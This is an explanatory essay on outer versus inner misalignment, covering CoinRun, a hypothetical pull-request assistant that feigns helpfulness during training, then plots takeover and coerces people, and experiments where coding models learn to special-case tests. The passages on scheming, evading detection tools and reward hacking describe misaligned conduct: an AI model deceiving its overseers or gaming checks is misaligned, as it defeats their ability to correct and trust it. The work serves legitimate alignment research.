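The strongest defense of the older distinction is that Ana and Ben would need different repairs. If both add levels with the coin in other places, Ana's function will reward the agent for finding the coin, but Ben's will still reward it for running to the end, so he has to rewrite his function. The code therefore helps predict what more varied training would do, even though it can't explain the agent's past training.

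Ana would not need many new levels, because Langosco and colleagues found that the agent generalised much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. If an agent that always runs right gets about half of those coins by accident, it misses only about 1% of all the coins in training. That small difference in reward was enough to change what the agent learned.

Ben might also be able to use his existing training if he can say what he wants. Armstrong and colleagues had an algorithm compare the training data with 50 unlabelled test levels and propose two reward functions, one for getting coins and one for going right. A person then looked at an example of each and chose coins. After further training on that function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that gave equal weight to both functions, without asking anyone, got it in 65.42%. The person's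 choice supplied one bit of information about the designers' intention that was missing from the original rewards.

Whether Ana's mistake counts as misspecification also depends on how broadly the word is defined. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment in the task specification. By that definition, CoinRun was badly specified, because the coin was always at the end of its training levels. Shah and colleagues call a specification correct if the feedback is correct, though the two works share four authors. Under either definition, the levels have the same defect and can be repaired in the same way.

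The equivalence argument does not cover every case of goal misgeneralization. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. A reward for picking up keys would have come at different moments and produced different updates, so the agent's behaviour is not a matter of how someone described the reward. The agent learned to put too much weight on keys even though the rewards distinguished keys from chests throughout training.

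## The pull-request assistant: what counts as wrong feedback?

CoastRunners and CoinRun are fairly easy to discuss because a program computed the reward, so anyone can work out what reward it would have given in a situation that never arose. When the reward comes from people's judgements, there is no code to check. Rohin Shah devised two scenarios in which this matters a lot.

A company trains an AI assistant to write *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers tell the assistant what they want and *merge* the pull requests they judge useful into the program. The assistant gets a reward for each merge. During training, the programmers' judgments are always correct. Once deployed, the assistant builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. We will call this the plain scenario.

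In the plotting scenario the same things happen, but we also learn what the assistant was thinking. It had noticed that it was in training. It wrote useful code to make the programmers believe it was helpful, and it was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah and colleagues had presented an earlier version of the story in 2022 as an example of goal misgeneralization. In that version, the assistant knew that researchers would shut it down if it did anything catastrophic, and it ended up bribing people to click "merge". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still explains misalignment in terms of misspecification and misgeneralization. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Those evaluators made mistakes, but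 the programmers in Shah's story never do, which removes the most obvious reason to blame the feedback.

### How researchers classified the two scenarios

Shah gave both scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers and asked whether each was outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous. A majority called the plain scenario outer, and almost everyone called the plotting scenario inner. Shah didn't publish exact counts, but many researchers must have answered "outer" for the first and "inner" for the second. If six people in a group of ten gave the first answer and nine gave the second, at least five gave both.

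Shah points out that these answers conflict, because the plotting scenario only adds information to the plain one. Anyone who thinks this information makes the failure clearly inner should, without it, call the failure either inner or ambiguous.

The answers are consistent if people were estimating probabilities. Suppose someone thinks the failure is inner if the assistant was plotting and outer if it wasn't, and puts the chance of plotting at 10%. Then "outer" is a sensible guess for the plain scenario, and "inner" is right for the one where the assistant was plotting. Shah doubts that this was the usual reasoning, since he would expect most researchers to find plotting reasonably likely. They might also have assumed that he had mentioned everything relevant, and concluded that there was no plotting when he didn't mention it. He considers this plausible but would bet against it, because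 people often describe an AI's behaviour without mentioning its internal reasoning.

Another of Shah's explanations fits the answers better. People may call a failure outer when the story is about the training process and inner when it is about the trained system's thoughts. But most failures involve both a training process that produced a bad system and harmful reasoning by that system, so the label depends on which part the storyteller describes. Some people also seem to reserve "inner" for deliberate deception. Shah objects that an AI deceives people in the vast majority of catastrophic scenarios, so that wouldn't distinguish them usefully either.

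This was a quick quiz, and the participants soon changed their minds when they discussed it. It is good evidence that experts use the terms loosely, but it doesn't rule out a careful definition that would work.

### Three schemes, each with a choice to make

Shah considers three ways to define the categories. Each gives consistent answers, but only after someone makes a choice that the scenarios leave open.

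The oldest and most common scheme compares the objective that the designers built in with what they wanted (outer) and with what the system does (inner). The objective this company built in could be how well a pull request implements the feature, as a programmer judges it, or the probability that a programmer merges it. The two always matched in training, but on the farm, a forced merge scores badly on the first and perfectly on the second. To choose between them, we have to decide whether the reward the company *would have* given on the farm is the one its programmers would choose at their desks or the one that follows when a captive programmer clicks merge.

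One reader replied that we often do know, since we can describe the farm to the programmers and ask them. But the same reader also made the more damaging point that a reward the assistant never received can't help explain the failure. This point also applied to Ana's and Ben's reward functions in CoinRun.

Under Shah's second scheme, only feedback the system received counts. If the feedback on the training data was bad, the failure is outer. If the feedback was good and the system still behaved badly in new situations, the failure is inner. This scheme doesn't require imagining rewards on the farm, but it does require a definition of good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, the programmers gave only good feedback, and both scenarios are inner failures. If it means rewarding good outputs only when the assistant chose them for good reasons, every reward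 in the plotting scenario was a mistake, and that failure is outer. The plain scenario is then ambiguous because we don't know the assistant's reasons.

Even so, whether the programmers were giving good feedback depends partly on how they would have treated some pull requests the assistant never wrote, such as one that left out a requested feature because the feature would have opened a security hole.

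Under the remaining scheme, we look for the root cause, using Ngo's test from *Outer vs inner misalignment* of how much the training rewards would have had to change. In the plain scenario, we can't apply this test without knowing why the assistant generalised as it did. In the plotting scenario, better rewards for behaviour could hardly have helped, because the behaviour was already good, which suggests that the root cause lies in the learner's inductive biases. But if the company had been able to penalise the plotting itself, changing the rewards might have been enough.

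| How the failure is sorted | Plain scenario | Plotting scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By objective, if the objective was useful code | Inner | Inner |
| By objective, if the objective was merges | Outer | Outer |
| By feedback, judging outputs alone | Inner | Inner |
| By feedback, judging outputs and reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |
| By root cause | Ambiguous | Inner, unless rewards could have penalised plotting |

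No row contains the most common pair of answers in Shah's quiz, outer for the plain scenario and inner for the plotting one.

Whether the programmers reward outputs alone or also consider the assistant's reasons affects what training can do. Suppose an honest assistant and a plotting one write equally useful code. If only outputs count, both get a reward of 1 per pull request, so the rewards don't favour either. Now suppose the company has a tool that reads the assistant's internal computations. The tool flags 60% of the pull requests that come from plotting and 10% of the honest ones, and the company withholds the reward for each one flagged. The honest assistant now averages 0.9 and the plotting one 0.4. This gives honesty a large advantage, but only over plotting that the tool can recognise. An assistant whose plotting the tool can't distinguish from honest thought also averages 0.9.

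### Byrnes: check the training record

Byrnes defends the distinction for what he calls *behaviorist* rewards, which depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. These include nearly all the rewards in the research literature, such as those for winning at chess or keeping a pole balanced. In *Reward Function Design*, he defines outer misalignment as rewarding behaviour that is "immediately contrary" to the programmer's intent, or penalising behaviour the programmer wanted. The CoastRunners boat is a clear example. Byrnes classifies both of Shah's scenarios as inner misalignment, because nobody can point to a moment in training when the assistant did something unwanted and got a reward for it.

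An advantage of this version is that an engineer can apply it by going through the training record, without guessing about farms or motives. Any rewards for useless code need correcting, and if there are none, the engineer can stop looking for mistaken merges. It is also the same test as asking whether a reward is misspecified as feedback, as long as "behaviour" means visible behaviour.

Byrnes thinks that rewards of this kind are a terrible basis for aligning powerful AI. He argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, and he expects the AI to learn to avoid getting caught. He therefore wants rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. But he writes in the current version of his chapter in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, revised in January 2026, that sorting failures into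 outer and inner "sometimes breaks down" for such rewards. Suppose the company's tool misses a plot and the assistant gets its reward. We could say that the company rewarded a bad thought, which sounds outer, or equally that it rewarded good code and the assistant generalised badly, which sounds inner.

So the distinction is clearest for training methods that Byrnes expects to fail. His remedy also doesn't match his diagnosis. He classifies the plotting scenario as inner, which suggests that the reward was fine, but he would prevent it by using a different reward.

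Shah thinks one could keep the distinction for rewards that depend on thoughts by defining good feedback as feedback that encourages the right action for the right reasons. He doubts this would sort many real failures, because most will be mixtures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise accepts that a goal can be both misspecified and misgeneralized. If programmers wrongly merged 3 of 1,000 pull requests and the assistant later built a farm, should we call the failure outer? Treating a single mistake as enough would give a clear rule, but failures in nearly every system trained on human judgements would then count as outer, even when the mistakes had nothing to do with the disaster.

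Byrnes raises a further problem with his own definition of inner alignment, under which an agent's learned estimates of reward should be accurate. Suppose the assistant chooses plans by such estimates and forced merges really would bring reward. An update that taught it this would improve its inner alignment by making its estimates more accurate, but would also make a farm look attractive. Byrnes calls this update bad even though it improves the estimates. In such cases, he suggests stepping outside the dichotomy and asking whether each update brings the agent's judgements closer to the designer's intentions. Turner would have designers ask much the same question about every update.

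### Wentworth: a tie is the objective's fault

John Wentworth reaches the opposite conclusion in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). He counts the training environment as part of what has to be aligned, so outer alignment requires that every system that performs well in training also performs well once people use it.

He considers a case in which training produces a policy that behaves badly in use. If that policy had the highest expected reward over the training situations, the failure is outer, because the objective and the environment allowed a bad policy to score best. If it did not, the training algorithm failed to find a policy with higher expected reward. So if optimisation fully succeeds, any failure to generalise is outer, including one that involves deception.

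Suppose the assistant was trained on 1,000 requests, and an honest assistant and a plotting one would tie for the highest score by getting all 1,000 pull requests merged. A more thorough search for high-scoring policies would not have ruled out the plotter, so the company has to change the rewards or the tasks. This is the most useful part of the argument, and it holds in both of Shah's scenarios. But suppose plotting distracted the assistant enough that the plotter got only 999 merges. A perfect optimiser would then have chosen the honest assistant, so Wentworth would attribute the failure to imperfect optimisation. A single merge would change how the failure is labelled, even though the farms are the same in both cases.

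Wentworth illustrates the difference with evolution. He calls birth control an outer failure from the point of view of reproductive fitness. Wanting it didn't reduce our ancestors' fitness because it wasn't available, so they evolved in an environment that didn't match the present one. Masturbation was available to them, and he thinks a more thorough optimiser would have eliminated it as a waste, so he calls it an inner failure. He worries that inner optimisers might exploit weaknesses in the search that produces them. Some genes do this by biasing which genes an offspring inherits, and they can persist even when they make the organism somewhat less fit.

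Ngo objected that on this definition practically every problem is outer. No training environment matches the real world exactly, and most plausible disasters involve an AI gaining abilities or opportunities that it lacked in training. If a problem did come up in training and survived, one could still blame the data by saying that it didn't come up often enough. Wentworth answered that he wasn't asking for identical environments, because a suitable design can make a system robust to the changes that matter. But his condition covers every system that does well in training, and nearly always some such system will do badly elsewhere. Another commenter gave the extreme case in which every training input has a 0 attached and every deployment input has a 1, so that "be aligned" becomes "be aligned during training".

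Hubinger disagreed with Wentworth about what the definition should cover. Hubinger's own definition concerned only the objective, and he took its infinite data to include the situations met in deployment. A deceptive model has to misbehave somewhere in those data, so he always classifies deception as inner. Wentworth replied that seeing every case isn't enough, because a learner also responds to how often each case occurs. For example, identical medical scans can come from patients with or without cancer. A system trained to predict cancer learns the more common answer for each scan, which can be wrong in a hospital with different patients, even if the system has seen every possible scan.

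After this exchange, Wentworth concluded that the disagreement was about definitions. Ngo and Hubinger were treating generalisation errors as inner failures by definition, which he accepted as reasonable, though he found the names misleading. In their terms, his claim is that outer alignment, good generalisation and full optimisation are together enough for alignment. That is still informative for a designer, but it no longer implies that the pull-request assistant is an outer failure.

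### Score the whole policy

A researcher who writes under the name davidad (2022), in *Reframing inner alignment*, built a plan for safety on a similar division, which he credits to Wentworth. He replaces the two kinds of alignment with two steps:

1. *Reward specification* is finding a function J that scores whole policies, such that any policy with a nearly optimal score is desirable.
2. *Adequate policy learning* is finding a policy π whose score is nearly optimal, meaning that J(π) is within some small margin ε of the highest possible score.

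If both steps succeed, the policy is safe. J depends on what a policy would do in every situation, including rare ones that never occur in training. The rewards from the programmers' merges are only a sample from which to estimate J. If J gives a low score to any policy that would build human farms, the pull-request assistant scores low in both of Shah's scenarios. The company failed at the second step, because it judged the assistant by a sample with no opportunity to build a farm.

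This plan is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what the assistant is thinking. A deceptive policy that is dangerous must do something bad in some situation, and J can penalise that directly. The plan also covers systems that are incompetent rather than deceptive, which may be just as deadly. davidad distrusts methods that search a network for signs of deception, because two networks can behave identically in every situation and still differ internally. Training that penalises what the detector finds may produce a version of the same policy that the detector misses, like the undetected plotter that averaged 0.9.

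The difficulty is defining J. davidad concedes that J needs a formal model of the world and is likely to be extremely hard to compute. He hopes to prove that a policy scores well without computing J in full, for instance with model checking, a family of methods for mathematically verifying a system's behaviour. One reader who applied the scheme to Shah's scenarios still found them ambiguous. J might stand for the programmers' judgement under normal circumstances, which the company sampled too narrowly, or for the physical process by which people come to click "merge". The reader preferred the second interpretation and considered both scenarios mainly failures of reward specification. The same choice came up in the scheme based on objectives.

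Erik Jenner, another commenter, argued that the problem of deception comes back in the model of the world. If the model differs from reality in a way the assistant can recognise, a policy can behave well everywhere in the model and build farms in reality. davidad replied that the size of the difference limits the danger. If the model's probability for any event is always within 1% of the true probability, the risk from this source should be about 1%. He wasn't sure of the exact theorem, but the reasoning is sound if the 1% applies to everything that happens while the policy is in use. If it applies separately to each of 100 days, the differences can add up to as much as 63%, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

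Turner's objection is harder to answer. He thought it extremely probable that some policies would exploit errors in J by doing bad things that J rated as fine. davidad agreed that this is true of most candidates for J and classified it as an outer alignment problem. That classification is right, but the plan then depends on a score that stays correct across all possible policies, which is the robust grading Turner thinks designers should avoid needing. The plan might still work if someone could define such a score, at least for the worst outcomes, as davidad hopes. It gives little help to a company whose score comes from programmers reading code.

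### Causes, conventions and plans

Other researchers still find the terms useful, though they don't expect them to classify every case. Ngo treats the difference between outer and inner failures as a matter of degree. He counts a bad goal as an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. He notes that some speculative proposals would base rewards on a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as well as on its behaviour. If these proposals work, more failures will count as outer. He sees this as an advantage, because turning an inner failure into an outer one that is easier to understand is a step towards fixing it.

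This does make a failure's classification depend on the tools available at the time. The plotting scenario might be an inner failure in 2022 and an outer one some years later, even though the assistant did and thought the same things. That is reasonable if the classification is meant to identify what the company could have done about the failure, though it would be strange in a description of what happened.

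Ngo extends the idea to systems that keep learning after deployment. Suppose the assistant first puts mild pressure on a reviewer, and the company penalises it. If a few updates are enough to change its goal, the company could have prevented the farms with better feedback, and Ngo would call the failure outer. If the assistant keeps its goal and only learns that people notice such pressure, better feedback at that stage would not have been enough. Ngo doesn't think we need to decide whether "a few" means up to 10 updates, 1,000 or 100,000. It matters more whether the assistant can do irreversible harm before the updates take effect.

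*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023) replaces the search for a primary cause with a list of causes, which can lie in the reward, the training environment and the learning algorithm at once. In a hide-and-seek game, for example, the hiders exploited a fault in the simulated physics to get rid of a ramp that the seekers needed. The usual diagnosis is a misspecified reward, but fixing the physics would also have solved the problem. For the pull-request assistant, the list might include rewards that ignored motives, tasks that offered no chance to coerce anyone, and a learner inclined to pursue merges. A commenter objected that such a list doesn't divide the safety problem into parts that researchers could solve separately and then combine. That is a fair criticism of the list as a research plan, but an engineer could still use it to investigate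 a particular failure.

Another proposal is to settle the matter by convention. On this view, the confusion arises because the assistant has a narrow job. People feel that a reward for writing code should only have to be right about code, and that an assistant should avoid enslaving its reviewers without being told. They also notice that a penalty for enslaving reviewers might have prevented the disaster. Both reactions are reasonable, so the company should decide in advance what the reward has to cover and what the rest of training has to cover. The reward was incomplete if it was supposed to cover coercion; otherwise it was adequate, and something else failed.

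A convention like this can prevent arguments about words and reveal a gap that nobody has taken responsibility for. But it doesn't show that the chosen part of the process can do the job it's given. For example, a company could make the reward responsible for shaping the assistant's motives even though its programmers can't detect those motives.

Shah concludes that we don't need to sort failures into outer and inner. He accepts that CoastRunners and CoinRun are clear cases but expects many failures not to fit either category. He finds the distinction useful for structuring a plan. Designers first choose a definition of good feedback, then build a process that gives such feedback. Finally, they look for new situations in which the system would act badly, and fix the problems they find by training on those situations or changing the learner. Building the feedback process roughly corresponds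 to outer alignment, and finding and fixing the problems to inner alignment, but the boundary depends on the definition. If good feedback has to take account of the assistant's reasons, then examining its thoughts for deception is part of building the feedback process, although most people would count that as inner alignment.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose first author was Shah, similarly groups broader risks by the measures that would reduce them. It notes that the groups overlap and leave some risks out.

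Even for plans, Shah would avoid the words "outer" and "inner" because they mislead people in practice. He prefers to ask how good the feedback was, how varied the training data was, and what the system knows that its overseers don't. These questions have definite answers in the plotting scenario. The feedback on the code was perfect. The training data included no chance to force anyone to merge anything. Only the assistant knew about its plan.

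This is more informative than either label and doesn't depend on treating reward as the assistant's goal, but it leaves open whether the programmers' rewards were mistakes. The programmers judged the code correctly and had no way of knowing the motive. If training on good outputs tends to improve a model regardless of the reasoning that produced them, a company can reasonably judge outputs alone. But if the model also learns from that reasoning, rewarding useful code can be bad feedback even when the code has no flaws.

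## A coding model trained only on honest solutions that learned to cheat

Turner had suggested that a model might pick up bad behaviour even if its training labels were perfect. To test this, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, trained a model only on honest code that had been written after thinking about how to cheat, and the model learned to cheat.

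### 146 honest solutions

Each task was a short programming problem with test cases in the prompt, and one of the test cases was wrong. In one task, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. An honest solution returns 0 and fails that test, while a cheating solution *special-cases* the test, for example by adding a line that returns 20 for exactly those inputs.

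The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write solutions under a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case incorrect tests, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. The model cheated 28% of the time, as judged by a second language model. For each problem, the researchers sampled ten solutions and kept one honest one at random, dropping the problem if all ten were cheats. This left 146 solutions.

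They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to imitate these solutions, including the reasoning the model had written before each one. Each training example was therefore an ordinary request followed by an honest solution. Azarbal and colleagues call this change of prompt *re-contextualization*. For comparison, they also trained the model on its honest solutions with the encouraging prompt left in.

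Mislabelled examples are an unlikely explanation for the effect, although one reader suspected that the judge had let some cheating through. Azarbal had read many of the solutions and searched them for words such as "incorrect" and "test", which turned up two or three cheats that the judge had missed, and the researchers removed them. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picks one of two pieces of code and no judge is needed.

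The labels perfectly separated honest solutions from cheating ones, but an honest solution could still be wrong. The researchers published a random sample of ten solutions. One is meant to count the swaps needed to sort a list of 0s and 1s, but it returns 1 for the list 0, 1, which is already in order. This looks like an ordinary mistake with no obvious connection to the tests.

### More cheating on the same kind of problem

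On held-out problems from the same distribution, the model trained without the encouraging prompt cheated significantly more often than the original model. The model trained with the prompt cheated less often. Both learned only from honest solutions, so the labels can't explain the difference.

The researchers also trained models only on cheating solutions, and these models cheated the most when the prompt was removed from training. Training on honest solutions without the prompt led to nearly as much cheating as training on cheating solutions with it. A commenter pointed out that this comparison sounds worse than it is. A model trained to cheat under an instruction to cheat may mainly learn to follow the instruction, so its cheating rate doesn't show how much cheating the same solutions could teach.

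The reasoning in the honest training set may help explain why the model learned to cheat. The model mentions the test cases in half of the 146 examples, states an intention to pass them in 32%, and notices that one is wrong in 20%. In the smallest-of-three task, it noticed the wrong test and considered adding a condition to get around it, then decided to write the correct logic first. Of the ten random examples, Azarbal rated two as comparably suspicious, one as borderline and seven as fairly innocent.

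The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same honest solutions from GPT-4o-mini, with mixed results. Training without the encouraging prompt made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheat less. Every model cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

Commenters suggested that the training makes a model think about cheating more often but makes those thoughts less likely to end in cheating. Some invented numbers show how this could raise cheating in one model and lower it in another. Suppose a model without the prompt talks about passing the tests 5% of the time, cheats in half of those cases, and never cheats otherwise, so it cheats 2.5% of the time overall. If imitation raises the talk to the 32% in the training set, and the honest endings halve the chance that such talk leads to cheating,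 the model now cheats in 0.32 × 0.25, or 8%, of cases. Another model might start out talking about passing the tests 80% of the time and cheating 40% of the time. If training brings it to the same figures, its cheating falls from 40% to 8%.

The same reasoning explains why the encouraging prompt made a difference. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini's output presumably discussed the tests at least as much as its filtered solutions did, so training on those solutions didn't increase such discussion.

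### Neither standard label fits

Training never rewarded this model for cheating. Its behaviour therefore can't be explained the way researchers usually explain specification gaming, by finding where training rewarded the unwanted behaviour, as it rewarded the CoastRunners boat for circling. Goal misgeneralization doesn't fit well either, because it concerns new situations, and these test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. The honest solutions also made clear what to do with a wrong test, whereas the CoinRun training levels left open whether the agent should go for the coin or the wall.

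A commenter replied that there was a shift, because the researchers filtered out cheating during training but not during evaluation. However, the filter changed only the answers, not the problems. Any training that rewards some answers and not others creates the same difference, so counting it as a shift would mean that nearly all reinforcement learning involves one.

A more relevant point is that the model hadn't fully learned the training set, since a model that matched it perfectly would never cheat on such problems. Another commenter expected much longer training to eventually reduce cheating, perhaps to below its original rate, but Azarbal and colleagues report no such run. On Wentworth's definition, this would be a failure of optimisation, because a better fit to the data was available. That classification is correct, but it wouldn't have warned anybody that training on 146 honest examples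 could at first increase cheating.

The model was trained by supervised fine-tuning, without a reward function, but filtering for honest solutions had much the same effect as rewarding them. If an honest solution earns 1 and a cheating one earns 0, the basic policy-gradient rule makes the honest solutions more probable and makes no update from the others. Imitating the filtered set does the same, except that here the model wrote its solutions under one prompt and learned from them under another.

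If we treat the filter as a reward, it is a sound target, because an agent that maximised it would never cheat. It failed as a tool for training this model on this data. Whether it was sound as feedback depends on what it was meant to assess. It classified the code correctly, but the model also learned to imitate the reasoning, which nobody had checked for bad intentions. If good feedback depends on reasons as well as outputs, as in one reading of the pull-request assistant, some of the 146 examples were mistakes.

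### Did training reinforce the reasons?

Turner called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He thought the training reinforced the model for avoiding special cases, but often for the wrong reasons, because the model was considering special cases when the training prompt didn't ask for them. He argued that if the result generalises, a trained policy depends on which intermediate computations are rewarded as well as on which outputs are.

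The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it tested only the effect of the reasoning that the model wrote down. A commenter pointed this out, distinguishing the written reasoning from the hidden computation that produces it. An update that makes the words more probable does not necessarily strengthen the computation behind them. Turner had accepted this in his November 2022 correction, although his comments on the experiment quote the original sentence. The commenter still thought the claim about hidden computation was probably largely true.

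This experiment could hardly have tested it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions under an instruction to pass the tests at any cost. Training omitted that instruction, so the update acted on a different computation, which assigned probabilities to the same words without the instruction. The original computation could affect the trained model only through the text it produced.

The comparison model raises another difficulty for Turner's reading. It too learned from honest solutions produced under the encouraging prompt, yet it cheated less, so suspicious reasoning alone was not enough to cause the effect. Azarbal and colleagues attribute the effect to test-seeking reasoning without matching encouragement in the prompt, which taught the model to bring up the tests unasked.

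Several readers asked for a more direct check, training on the code without the reasoning. If the reasoning is responsible, most of the extra cheating should disappear. Azarbal agreed that this would be very informative, but the researchers had not done it. One reader gave an 80% chance that removing only the examples that state an intention to pass the tests would at least halve the effect in the other models. Azarbal predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the rest.

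The same reader thought the filter might have contributed by removing the problems on which the model was most inclined to cheat. On the remaining problems, the model may have been able to do little more than talk about cheating. Picking from ten attempts should limit this effect, because one honest attempt is enough to keep a problem in. Even if the model cheats on a problem 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts is honest.

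The code by itself could also have carried the tendency to cheat. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. For example, when a model that loves owls writes sequences of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers develops a preference for owls. The effect also occurs with code and written reasoning, but it depends on the two models having similar base models, so Azarbal and colleagues tried other models. In all of them, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it. They concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal, though a subliminal part might explain why it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

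The size of that part is hard to determine. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It also notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily apply this explanation to GPT-4o-mini. In a later comment on related work, Azarbal still thought that suspicious reasoning and subliminal learning were probably both involved. In that work, stricter filters on the reasoning had reduced the misalignment but not eliminated it. Azarbal suggested having another model rewrite all the reasoning, but warned that separating the two causes would be tricky because the reasoning may carry most of the subliminal signal.

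### Who saw it coming

Turner also claimed some credit for the prediction. He thought that before his 2022 essay, most people saw reinforcement learning as a sieve, or as a carrot and stick, and that few, with Byrnes as a possible exception, had speculated that *why* a policy acts controls how it generalises. He acknowledged that his own prediction had been vague. He had wondered whether a model could learn to cheat from perfect feedback, but had not predicted that it would do so through suspicious reasoning.

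A commenter objected that researchers had discussed well before 2022 how policies can get high reward for the wrong reasons, under the names of goal misgeneralization and deceptive misalignment. The objection is fair, since Shah's story of a plotting assistant describes such a policy, and both it and the CoinRun experiment came before Turner's essay.

But another reader pointed out a difference between those cases and this one. The plotting assistant gets its rewards *because* it is plotting, and running right took the CoinRun agent to the coin, but talking about special cases did nothing to help GPT-4o-mini write an honest solution. That talk was in the text, and the model learned it along with everything else. This is easier to anticipate by thinking about updates than by thinking about which goals would score well, so Turner's view does seem to have been useful for coming up with the experiment.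 Others could have guessed the result once somebody had described the set-up, and one commenter thought most of the credit should go to the idea for the experiment.

### Why deployed models cheat

Azarbal and colleagues say that their mechanism is "almost certainly not" why frontier models cheat today. They confirmed the effect only in this coding task and its multiple-choice variant, where they deliberately changed the prompt. But they worry that other kinds of training might make models reason more about cheating, which could lead to more actual cheating however well the reward detects it. A commenter suggested some habits that could have this effect in models, such as thinking about how they are being evaluated or caring about a high score. Nobody in the discussion had evidence that ordinary training works this way.

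The result matters for how people diagnose cheating. METR, a group that tests AI systems, found frontier models cheating on its tasks. In a footnote quoted by a commenter on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, METR notes that the models get no reward for their scores on those tasks. METR takes the cheating as evidence that the models learned to cheat in training to get more reward. Azarbal replied that this is plausible but not the only explanation. For instance, well-specified training might have taught the models a persistence that turns into cheating when a task is too hard.

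In that post, Azarbal proposes separate names for the two things that people call reward hacking. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* means getting high training reward in a way the developers would have preferred not to reward. *Task gaming* means cheating on a task that the prompt describes, whatever the cause. Sycophancy learned from a flawed preference model is misspecified-reward exploitation but not task gaming, and the model trained on honest solutions is an example of the reverse. Azarbal considers it unhelpfully broad to say that the fine-tuning had an implicit reward that was misspecified, because any bad result of any training would then count as reward misspecification. This is a good objection to inventing a reward after the fact, but the filter in this experiment was a real rule that the researchers could have extended to the reasoning.

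Extending it may make sense even where final answers are easy to check. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which studies shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that models guess and verify because a reward for the final answer is the same whether they derived the answer or found it by searching. It recommends penalising the process too, but leaves a controlled training experiment for later. However, as with the penalty for lying that Byrnes discusses, a model might only learn to avoid getting caught by leaving its cheating out of its written reasoning. Azarbal counts this as misspecified-reward exploitation, so trying to correct the model's reasons could introduce the fault that the honest training set had avoided.

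## A coding model trained on cheating solutions that learned to cheat less

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on solutions that all cheated, which seems a plain case of faulty feedback. They changed the requests without correcting any of the solutions, and the model cheated less than one trained on the same solutions with the original requests. This result is nearly the reverse of the experiment in which honest solutions taught GPT-4o-mini to cheat.

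The method takes four steps:

1. Collect requests and responses that teach a useful skill together with a fault.
2. Keep every response, but add a sentence to each request that asks for the fault.
3. Fine-tune the model to imitate the responses.
4. Use the model with ordinary requests, without the added sentence.

### Code that works on one input

The problems came from MBPP, a standard collection of short Python exercises. Each request described a function and showed one test. In one exercise, the function had to find a number's smallest prime divisor, and the test checked that it returned 2 for the input 10. The training solution always returned 2. The inoculated version of the request added an instruction to write code that would pass the test shown and fail on everything else. The model was the base version of Qwen-2-7B, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

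Wichers and colleagues then gave the model new problems with ordinary requests and ran its answers on the visible test and two hidden ones. They counted an answer as correct if it passed all three, and as a cheat if it passed the visible test but failed the others. They averaged the results over five training runs.

The inoculated models cheated less and solved more problems than models trained on the unchanged requests. All four inoculation prompts also worked better than leaving the training requests unchanged and asking for a general solution at test time. Two of the four produced models that did better than Qwen-2-7B did before training. Irrelevant additions, such as an instruction not to write C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

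Wichers and colleagues think the model improved despite studying only cheating solutions because those solutions still taught it Python syntax and how to respond to instructions. A base model has a lot to learn about both, so it is easy to improve. Mixtral Instruct, which could already follow instructions, solved only slightly more problems after inoculated training than before.

### Faults without a wrong answer

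Three other experiments tested different faults, and in two of them each training response was correct. In one, Llama 3 8B learned to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Wichers and colleagues selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored 2 or less, then reversed this pattern in the test reviews. Stating the pattern in the training requests recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed selection.

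Gemma 2B learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model agreed, but it also learned to agree with wrong answers. Most prompts that asserted the user was right, or told the model to act as if so, reduced this. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. But *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation rarely led a model to correct the user's mistake on a version of the task rebuilt to prevent shortcuts.

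An engineer who searched these two training records for wrong responses, as Byrnes recommends, would find none. The examples fitted both the intended rule and an unintended one, as with the coin in CoinRun. Inoculation therefore applies to ambiguous data as well as to faulty feedback.

In the remaining experiment, Qwen-2-7B learned to write persuasive replies from 24,000 Reddit examples that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five inoculation prompts led to less harassment than the simpler remedy, and those four also slightly increased persuasiveness.

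### Choosing the request

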